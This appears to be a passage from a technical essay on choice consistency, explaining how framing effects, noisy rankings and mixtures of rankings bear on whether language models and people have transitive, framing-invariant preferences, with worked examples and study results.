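The averages are the same as those of Jim's adviser, whose ranking changed with the day of the week. A chooser who never makes mistakes needs at least three framings to produce this pattern, because two rankings that disagree about a pair average exactly 50% on it. Two framings are enough if she is surer of some answers than others. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the chooser ranks the options a, b, c in one framing, with probabilities of 0.9 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.9 for a over c. In the other, she ranks them b, c, a, with probabilities of 0.8 for b over a, 0.9 for b over c and 1 for c over a. On average she picks a over b 55% of the time, b over c 75% and c over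 a 55%, which is a cycle.

The third kind of error is harder to notice, because the average is a perfectly ordinary ranking:

| Comparison | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| a over c | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| c over b | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Ranking | a, b, c | c, a, b | a, c, b |

The chooser never ranks a over c over b in either framing. Yet the averages satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, so a researcher would have no reason to be suspicious of them.

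Collecting more data does not help. With two opposite framings, asking each question a thousand times would only bring the average closer to 50%. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* makes the same point about groups of people, whose pooled preferences may not resemble those of any member, however large the sample.

As Wasson and colleagues point out, averaging answers across framings can create a fit to a mixture of rankings but never remove one. If the answers in each framing fit a mixture, their average does too, because we can pick a framing at random and then draw a ranking from that framing's mixture. Bob's adviser has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which fit no mixture. If a second framing reversed all her preferences, the probabilities there would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which also fit no mixture. But the averages would all be 0.5, and an equal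 mixture of any ranking and its opposite fits them exactly. This is how Gemini's pooled moral judgments could pass the test for a mixture even though all 12 of its separate sets had failed it.

### Testing pooled answers against a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues suspected that language models look inconsistent because their pooled answers combine several consistent rankings. They gave seven open models four tasks, each with 50 items, and asked about every pair:

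- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a self-driving car sacrifice in an unavoidable crash?
- Which of two US cities has more people?
- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each question came in four wordings and both orders, with several repetitions of each version. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the pooled answers, by measuring how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks a over b 80% of the time, b over c 70% and a over c only 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items, counting it as zero where there was no violation.

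Sampling error also produces shortfalls, so they estimated how large these would be if the model had only one ranking:

1. They calculated how often each item won against the other 49.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts the result of each comparison from the difference between the two items' win rates. The curve could have any shape, provided that a larger difference never made the stronger item less likely to win.
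3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and calculated the average shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. Some of the violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

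Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, whatever the form of the noise, as long as the noise is the same for every item. If the noise differs between items, a Thurstonian model or a chooser like Bob's adviser can violate strong stochastic transitivity with only one ranking.

### Violations within one wording and order

Since pooling can create violations, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfalls were still larger than a single noisy ranking would produce for every model on every task in all eight versions. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

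Changes of framing therefore cannot explain all of the inconsistency. A chooser with one consistent ranking per framing is useful for showing that transitivity and invariance are separate, but many models only approximate it.

These results do not show how many cycles remained within a framing, because a shortfall can occur without a cycle. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 have a shortfall of 20 points, although the majority choices form a ranking. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) counted cycles in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. They had 20 open models choose between gambles written in six formats, with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize in one of three ways. After averaging over the two orders, they found cycles in 330 of 6,000 sets of three gambles, or 5.5%.

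Two-thirds of these cycles matched a pattern that Tversky reported in people in 1969. The model took the larger prize when the chances of winning were almost equal, but the better chance when they differed more. A chooser who follows this rule will have cycles in every framing.

Fixing the order of the options can even create cycles, because it leaves the position effect in place. Suppose a model values a, b and c at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on the log-odds scale, and being listed first adds 1. If a always comes before b and c, and b always comes before c, the gaps are as follows:

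- a against b: 0 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so the model picks a 55% of the time.
- b against c: 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2, so it picks b 55% of the time.
- a against c: 0 − 1.6 + 1 = −0.6, so it picks c 65% of the time.

The model has a single ranking and a constant position effect, but its majority choices form a cycle. Swapping every pair gives the ranking c over b over a, as does averaging the two orders. Some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found within a fixed order could arise this way. Averaging over the two orders within each wording would be a better control.

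The letters labelling the items are another possible cause. In the published procedure, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and kept them in every wording and order. If a model tends to pick some letters over others, it would favour the same item in all eight versions because of its letter. Chawla and colleagues described a check for this but concentrated on wording and order.

### How many rankings?

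Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a score θᵢ and sets the probability of choosing i over j at σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve. An item whose score is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. In the extended version, the chooser first draws ranking k with probability πₖ. She then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the scores for that ranking:

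P(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

The table shows the effective number of rankings, which takes their weights into account. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. An asterisk marks estimates that failed the researchers' checks for reliable fitting.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
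| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The numbers close to 5 are less certain, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five rankings less accurately in simulations.

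A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models seemed to have at least two rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact. DeepSeek placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values.

Chawla and colleagues also analysed people's choices on the moral dilemmas and found an effective number of 2.6 rankings across the human data. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's only ranking resembled the most common human ranking, with a correlation of 0.68. The human data combine answers from many people, so they do not show that any individual had more than one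 ranking.

In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fitted model needed only one ranking. One of these was OLMo on half-lives, even though its answers had some of the largest shortfalls within a fixed wording and order. The fitted model therefore does not explain those violations as the result of several rankings.

To check whether the extra rankings did more than fit noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted how often each item would win in the hidden pairs. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

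Even if several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does, the model may not be switching between rankings. It might instead compare items on several dimensions, giving each dimension more weight for some pairs than for others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

The fitted rankings also can't be matched to particular framings, because Chawla and colleagues added up the wins over all wordings and orders before fitting the mixture. One ranking might come mainly from one wording, or all of them might occur in every wording. The totals don't always determine even the number of rankings. For example, two opposite rankings with equal weights give 50% on every pair, and the formula can give the same result with one ranking if every choice is a coin toss.

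### Why mixtures fit in one study and fail in another

These results are compatible with the moral study, in which a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of 60 sets of answers, because the two studies tested mixtures differently. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, which an imperfect mixture can do. Both studies use the same general idea of a mixture. Any probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' formula can produce would pass the moral study's test, because a noisy ranking and a coin toss can each be written as a mixture of strict rankings.

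The data also differ. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues combined eight versions of every question, and pooling can only make a mixture easier to fit. The moral study's own results became easier to fit after averaging, with four of the five models passing. Wasson and colleagues also turned reasoning off and read probabilities from the first token, while Chawla and colleagues counted final answers, some of which followed written reasoning.

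Song and colleagues used the first-token method too, but averaged over the two orders before testing. A mixture fitted 87% of their sets when the gambles used fractions and 91% when they used percentages. Their sets had only five options and ten pairs, so a mixture had fewer probabilities to reproduce.

A high pass rate on this test can mean that a model has weak preferences. Raising the temperature, which moves every probability towards 50%, increased the average number of sets that passed from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. Models without chat training passed more often than those with it (28.5 against 24.9), although fewer of their sets had a majority ranking (19.9 against 24.4). Song and colleagues warn that the higher pass rate at high temperatures probably does not reflect more coherent preferences.

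Researchers have had a similar argument about people. *Risky decision making* notes that a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the answers that Tversky interpreted as intransitive in 1969. But in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected to how Regenwetter and colleagues tested such mixtures. A mixture that includes cyclic preferences can produce choice probabilities that pass their test, so he argued for examining whole patterns of answers instead of the share of choices on each pair. With language models, this means keeping answers from the same framing together.

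### Scoring the two requirements separately

To test transitivity and invariance separately, a researcher should ask about every pair in every framing several times, starting a new conversation for each question because earlier answers can strongly influence later ones. When Song and colleagues showed twelve models a record of their last ten choices, the average number of sets that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. For one version of Llama 2, the number ranged from 0 to 30 depending on the sequence of questions.

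The first score is the number of cycles within each framing. If there are n options, no ties, and option i wins wᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

Seven options that form a ranking have 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the formula gives 35 − 35 = 0. The researcher can then compare the count with simulations of a chooser who has one ranking and makes occasional mistakes. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, a study of human moral judgment, made this kind of comparison, counting contradictions separately in each framing. Between 71% and 78% of people had none. Among simulated people who made one random mistake in 21 choices but were otherwise consistent, only about 38% had none.

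The second score is the correlation between framings, which is the share of pairs on which the answers agree minus the share on which they disagree. It uses only pairs, so it works even when the answers contain a cycle.

The third step is to calculate the same correlation between repeated runs of one framing. A chooser with one ranking who errs on 10% of her answers will answer 18% of pairs differently in two runs, so the correlation between the runs is 0.82 − 0.18, or 0.64. A correlation of 0.64 between framings would then not be evidence of a framing effect.

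If errors are independent and equally common on every pair, and the framing reverses a share f of her preferences, then

correlation between framings = correlation between runs × (1 − 2f).

With correlations of 0.64 between runs and 0.32 between framings, f is 0.25, so the framing has reversed a quarter of her preferences. This estimate is rough because people and models tend to make more mistakes on close pairs, which are also the easiest to reverse. When researchers read probabilities directly from a model, as in the moral study, the same prompt always gives the same result, so the correlation between runs is 1.

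The table shows what the three scores would be for some simple choosers:

| Chooser | Cycles within a framing | Correlation between runs | Correlation between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking in both framings | None | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite rankings in the two framings | None | 1 | −1 |
| Same cycle among three options in both framings | One | 1 | 1 |
| Coin tosses | A quarter of triples | About 0 | About 0 |

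### What repeated runs of one prompt miss

Some researchers measure incoherence by how much a model's answers vary when they repeat a question. This measure would distinguish the coin tosser in the table from the other three choosers, but not those three from each other.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a measure of this kind. They split a model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance, the spread of its answers around that average. Their incoherence score is the variance divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose answers vary randomly but are correct on average scores 1.

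Each score is based on about 30 answers per question. For two sets of exam-style questions, the answers came from placing ten different selections of worked examples before the question and collecting three answers with each. For questions about AI safety, they came from repeating the same prompt 30 times. The worked examples vary the context somewhat, but they do not reword the question.

Suppose a model always answers a yes/no question correctly in framing F and incorrectly in framing G, and we code correct answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. A researcher who uses only F finds no error. One who uses only G finds error that is all bias, so the incoherence score is 0. If the researcher combines the framings, the average answer is 0.5, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, and the incoherence score is 0.5, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

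The score also requires a correct answer, which a question about preferences may not have. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers differed. A model with a stable cycle would show no variation on this measure.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance without affecting the bias. Averaging therefore makes a model more predictable within one framing, but it would not correct a preference that reverses in another. Averaging 32 answers in F and, separately, 32 in G would only make the two opposite results more certain.

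## When a different description justifies a different ranking

A low correlation between a chooser's rankings under two framings counts against her only if both framings offer her the same options. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about when two framings offer the same options, and about whether a chooser who accepts that they do must rank the options the same way under both.

### Who decides that two descriptions are equivalent?

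On the strict view, a chooser who would recognise two descriptions as the same problem should rank the options the same way under both. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with two treatments for lung cancer. One version of their question said that of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and the recovery period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation therapy, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. The other version gave the same statistics as deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18% of the people who read about survivors and 44% of those who read about deaths, and the wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients. Subtracting each figure from 100 turns either version into the other, so on the strict view nothing could justify the difference.

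Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, points out that two descriptions can present "the same problem" in two senses. In the first, they are logically equivalent, so each is true whenever the other is. In the second, they also give a reader the same grounds for inferring anything else that matters to her choice. He argues that rationality could require the same choice under both descriptions only if they are equivalent in the second sense, and that no test for this equivalence is generally accepted.

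Kahneman later proposed that a chooser is not incoherent if she looks at both versions and still thinks the difference justifies different choices. He and Tversky expected people to want consistent answers, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) observe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the two men offered only anecdotes as evidence. Deborah Frisch asked people who had chosen differently in the two versions of the disease problem whether they should have treated the versions alike. In one experiment, 69% said they should have, but in another, only 47% did.

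McKenzie and colleagues then explained the arguments to people. Participants rated how lean ground beef was when it was described as "85% lean" and again when it was described as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and let them revise their ratings, which 15% did. After reading an argument for consistency and one against it, only 2% made further changes, and on average people became slightly more tolerant of inconsistent ratings. In a version of the disease problem, about 20% switched programmes between wordings. Those who switched considered switching more reasonable than those who didn't, and the arguments made almost no difference to either group.

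These results undermine the claim that everyone accepts invariance on reflection. They are weaker evidence that invariance is mistaken, because people who have just given two different answers have a motive to call both reasonable. McKenzie and colleagues mention another study of how people respond to such principles, which had rather different results.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

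Outside the laboratory, speakers choose their descriptions for a reason. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, complain that researchers interpret their experiments as if they had surgically implanted a framing in the participant's brain. If speakers tend to use one wording in some circumstances and another in others, a listener can learn about the circumstances from the wording, so two logically equivalent statements can provide different evidence. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

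In one experiment, people sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. They tended to choose the cup that had started full. When asked for "a half-full cup", they were more likely to choose the one that had started empty. They inferred something about the cup's history from the wording, although both cups now held the same amount.

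Speakers also reveal their opinions through the description they choose. People asked to describe a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects were more likely to mention the successes if they had read that the team was impressive, and the failures if they had read that it was not. A manager who gives more money to a team described as having "30 successes" than to one described as having "20 failures" may be responding sensibly to the speaker's apparent opinion.

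An example with numbers shows how leakage can reverse a ranking without any change in values. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the standard one. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient who doesn't know how well the standard treatment works can reason as follows:

- If she hears a survival rate, the chance that the new treatment is better is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.
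- If she hears a death rate, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

She should prefer the new treatment in the first case and the standard one in the second. If she already knew the standard treatment's survival rate, she could compare the two figures directly and would learn nothing more from the wording about which treatment was better.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a basketball experiment that supports this account. People valued a player more highly when told he "made 40% of shots" than when told he "missed 60% of shots". Other participants read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read about shots made guessed lower. A third group read both percentages along with one of those guesses. People given the lower guess valued the player more highly, even though everyone in the group had read the same record. In a second experiment, people who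 knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player achieves. But they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

A listener can draw the intended inference and still reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 597 people read that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do "just as well as" boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and half read the reverse. Among those who did not say these statements influenced their judgment, 77% of the first group said boys were naturally more skilled, compared with 35% of the second. People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to show the effect. But a reporter's word order is poor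 evidence about natural ability, and here the experimenters had assigned it at random. A researcher who defends a framing effect as rational must show that speakers' habits carry the information and that the information is relevant to the choice.

Nobody has yet shown that the different descriptions in the disease problem justify different rankings. Each framing describes both programmes in the same terms, either as lives saved or as deaths, so readers would have to infer from the wording that one programme was better. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether information leaked by the choice of wording can explain such choices.

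### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Another defence of people's choices in the disease problem is that the two versions of the sure programme might not describe the same outcome. Saying that 200 people will be saved leaves open what happens to the other 400. If readers take the statement to mean that at least 200 will be saved, they may expect 250 survivors. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, they may expect 450 deaths, leaving 150 survivors. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so for these readers the sure programme is better than the gamble in the first wording and worse in the second.

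*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment on how people read the numbers. After choosing between programmes for 600 people in a war zone, 64% said they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". When the sure option stated what would happen to all 600 people, the share who answered "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared. When a problem explained the number by stating that there were only 200 doses of vaccine, 71% took "200 people will be saved" to mean at most 200, and another team found no framing effect with this explanation.

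People answered the question about meaning after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that best justified their choice. Changing the options themselves avoids this problem. Mandel had done this in an earlier experiment by adding the word "exactly", which halved the gap between the two wordings. Joe and Leif point out that the reduction could easily have been chance, since each condition had only about 38 people. They repeated the experiment with about 98 in each and found a strong effect despite the added word. A colleague of theirs had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years, with the same result.

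Adding "exactly" still leaves out what happens to the other people. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) ran an experiment with 1,697 American adults. Of these, 477 saw complete descriptions of both options and 118 saw the standard wording. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the sure option in these experiments.

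| Experiment | Wording of the sure option | Described as gains | Described as losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's earlier experiment, from Joe and Leif | Standard | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel's earlier experiment, from Joe and Leif | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Classroom version, from Joe and Leif | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| DeKay | Standard | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 points |
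| DeKay | Complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 points |

Complete descriptions removed more than half of the effect but not all of it. Earlier experiments that found no effect with complete descriptions were mostly small, with fewer than 100 people, and could have missed a difference of 10 points. The "at least" reading may therefore contribute to the standard result, but it cannot explain the effect that remains when the description accounts for everyone. It is also implausible in some related problems. As McKenzie and colleagues note, few people would read a sure gain in a money gamble as a minimum, yet choices still depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

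### Values that leave the ranking open

The strict view assumes that one option is better by the chooser's own standards, or that the two are exactly equal. Exact equality is rare, so on this view, someone whose choice changes with the framing has usually chosen wrongly at least once. McKenzie and colleagues reject the assumption because a person's values may be too imprecise to rank every pair of options.

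They give the example of a chooser who considers one quality between two and three times as important as another, but has no exact weight for it. Suppose she has to rank three flats, each scored for location and size, and location is the more important quality.

| Flat | Location | Size | Total if location counts double | Total if location counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
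| b | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| c | 3 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

An advertisement about floor space may lead her to use the lower weight and rank c over b over a, while one about the neighbourhood may lead her to use the higher weight and reverse the ranking to a over b over c. Both rankings are transitive, and neither conflicts with anything she values. Under either weight, though, she must prefer flat a to one that scores 4 for location and 6 for size, so a framing that reversed that preference would lead her into a mistake.

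If she were exactly indifferent between flats a and c, a tiny improvement to a would make her prefer it. But if her values don't rank the two flats, she may still have no preference after the improvement.

Values can also conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, as summarised by McKenzie and colleagues, argues that a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to look at the choice in more than one way. The student can see leaving as resistance or as abandoning his mother. Each framing brings out a genuine reason, and he would understand his situation less well if he could see only one. If the conflict remains unresolved, he may choose differently under different framings without being irrational.

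A defender of the strict view can reply that a student who has both reasons in mind has them however the choice is described. If those reasons favour staying, they favour it under both descriptions. If they don't settle the matter, he may do either, but the wording then breaks a tie without giving him a reason. The usual experimental results are also hard to attribute to an ability to move between several views, because most participants see one wording and adopt the view it suggests. McKenzie and colleagues say that much work remains to show that a given framing effect comes from the flexibility Bermúdez describes, and that he does not explain the disease problem this way himself.

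Bermúdez also applies his account to cooperation, where the economist Michael Bacharach had developed a similar idea. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to Grüne-Yanoff's summary, Bacharach thought that a player who asks "What should I do?" will betray, and one who asks "What should we do?" will cooperate. The two questions concern different agents, which makes this a more persuasive case for rational framing but also makes it doubtful that this is one problem under two descriptions.

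### The order in which reasons come to mind

Gold and List's model gives a more exact account of how two sets of reasons can lead to opposite choices. In the model, a person considers propositions one at a time. She has an initial disposition towards each, which is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She follows this disposition unless the propositions she has already accepted settle the matter, in which case she accepts what follows from them.

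Gold and List apply this to the disease problem. They assume that the wording determines which facts and principles she considers first:

| Step | Wording about lives saved | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sure programme is certain to save some people. | The sure programme condemns some people to certain death. |
| 2 | The gamble might save nobody. | The gamble might let everyone live. |
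| 3 | It is not worth risking that nobody is saved. | It is unacceptable to condemn anyone to certain death if everyone might live. |
| 4 | So the sure programme is better. | So the gamble is better. |

All four facts are true of the programmes, and she is disposed to accept both principles in step 3. Her conclusion depends on which principle she reaches first.

Let φ be the proposition that the sure programme is better. The order in which she considers propositions can change her verdict on φ if and only if there are two internally consistent sets of propositions, all of which she is disposed to accept, where one set implies φ and the other implies its negation. Gold and List call such dispositions implicitly inconsistent. She need not be disposed to accept both φ and its negation, so she could review her opinions one by one without noticing a contradiction. A framing effect also requires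 two presentations that lead her to consider the propositions in the relevant orders.

Thinking longer doesn't remove the effect in this model. Suppose she has reached step 4 under the first wording, then considers the facts about deaths, followed by the second principle. Together with those facts, that principle would imply that the gamble is better, but what she has already accepted implies that it is not, so she rejects the principle. Someone who considered the same propositions in the opposite order would keep the second principle and reject the first. To remove the effect, she has to revise her dispositions, for example by deciding that neither principle holds without exception.

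The model also allows preferences to be transitive within a framing. Each principle ranks every programme that has a certain feature above every programme that lacks it, and such a rule cannot produce a cycle on its own.

There is some evidence that different questions direct people to different facts. Gold and List cite an experiment that recorded how long people looked at the probabilities and payoffs of bets. Those whose preferences reversed spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. But Grüne-Yanoff notes that their model depends on claims about actual mental processes, which framing researchers have rather neglected. Even if the model describes those processes correctly, it explains a reversal by the chooser's inconsistent beliefs, so it does little to justify it.

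### Labels, paraphrases and writing tasks

These arguments apply to language models too, and the changes of framing in the earlier experiments differ in how well anyone could defend them.

A reversal is hardest to defend when only the labels or positions have been swapped. Grok reversed most of its moral ranking when the same stories changed places. It favoured different positions for different pairs, so no single habit of speakers, such as mentioning the worst act first, would explain the reversals. It is also hard to argue that Grok's values left those pairs unranked, since the pairs included eating off a corpse and sponsoring a bake sale. Imprecise values are a more plausible defence for the baby names, where a model had little reason to prefer either option.

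A paraphrase should usually change little, but leakage is possible. Models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so a model may have learned to infer from "85% survive" that a treatment is unusually good. A researcher could look for this with the methods Sher and McKenzie used on people. She would tell a model how a treatment compares with others and see which statistic it quotes, then give it a statistic and ask how the treatment compares. She could also supply the missing comparison, or tell the model that a coin toss had determined the wording. If the model's answer still depended on the wording, leakage would be a poor explanation. It is already a poor explanation for the portfolios, because a reader can infer no more from an entry such as "expected return = 8%" than from a full sentence with the same figure.

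Changing the writing task is different because the model has to decide what belongs in the piece. A vlog and a news article have different audiences, so a model may reasonably name a different country in each as having better vibes, but a country's life expectancy is the same in both. The models also answered differently across tasks when asked which outcome is preferable, and this question falls between the other two cases. The essay's purpose is relevant if the model takes the question to mean "Which outcome should this essay favour?", but not if the model is reporting which outcome is better. Researchers could separate the two interpretations by keeping the writing task in the prompt but asking for a judgment that will not appear in the piece.

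### What a reversal can cost

The stamp dealer in the earlier example could make money from a chooser whose ranking changes with the wording. Suppose the chooser starts with c, prefers a to c under wording F and c to a under wording G, and will pay $1 for each swap. After one trade under each wording, she has c again and $2 less, although neither ranking contains a cycle. The dealer can then repeat both trades.

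Her preferences must be strong enough for her to pay the dealer's fees. She has to value a at least $1 more than c under F, and c at least $1 more than a under G, so the change of wording must shift the difference between their values by at least $2. If it turns a 60-cent preference for a into a 60-cent preference for c, her ranking reverses but this dealer earns nothing.

The dealer does best by controlling the wording, because he can then switch it before every offer and earn $1 each time. He can also profit by offering swaps as the wording varies by chance. If a coin toss sets the wording before each offer, it has an even chance of differing from the last, so she pays an average of 50 cents per offer. She is safe if the wording never changes or if she chooses it herself. A language model that shops for someone may not control the wording, because sellers usually write their own product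 descriptions.

Something like this happened when Lichtenstein and Slovic took their bets to a casino. Of the gamblers who chose the safer bet (H), 81% put a higher price on the riskier one (L). Gold and List report that some became "money pumps", who kept paying the experimenters to switch between the bets without ever playing them. A person who prices L at $5 and H at $3 but chooses H over L can lose money if she is willing to buy and sell at those prices. She buys L for $5, exchanges it for H, and sells H for $3, again losing $2 a round.

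A chooser who remembers her trades can stop after the first round, losing only $1 to the dealer, if she refuses to pay for anything she has already paid to give up. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people protect themselves by carrying an arbitrary early choice forward to later ones. Two people with this habit may still end up with opposite rankings, because their first choices depend on the wording they saw first. A comparison between groups would therefore still show a framing effect, even though neither person would keep losing money.

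Noticing that the descriptions are equivalent also works, if she then settles on one ranking. The arguments for rational framing effects do not require her to keep trading. In the earlier example, a patient who heard a survival rate from one doctor and a death rate from another, independent doctor would be left with a 40% chance that the new treatment is better. She would learn nothing new if the doctors repeated themselves, so she would have no reason to keep changing her mind. She should also ignore the hints of a dealer who picks his words to make her trade.

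Memory helps less when the loss comes from a single pair of decisions. In the problem where 73% of people took a sure gain and a risky loss, that combination had the same odds as the opposite one but worse outcomes. Both decisions were on the same page, so people had nothing to remember, but they had to add up the outcomes to see the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations can be real errors, but doubt that many exist outside laboratories.

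A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of past trades, and it may receive only one wording at a time. Its developer could give it a record of earlier trades or have it rewrite every offer in a standard form before deciding. Rewriting requires no record, but it works only if both wordings produce the same standard form.
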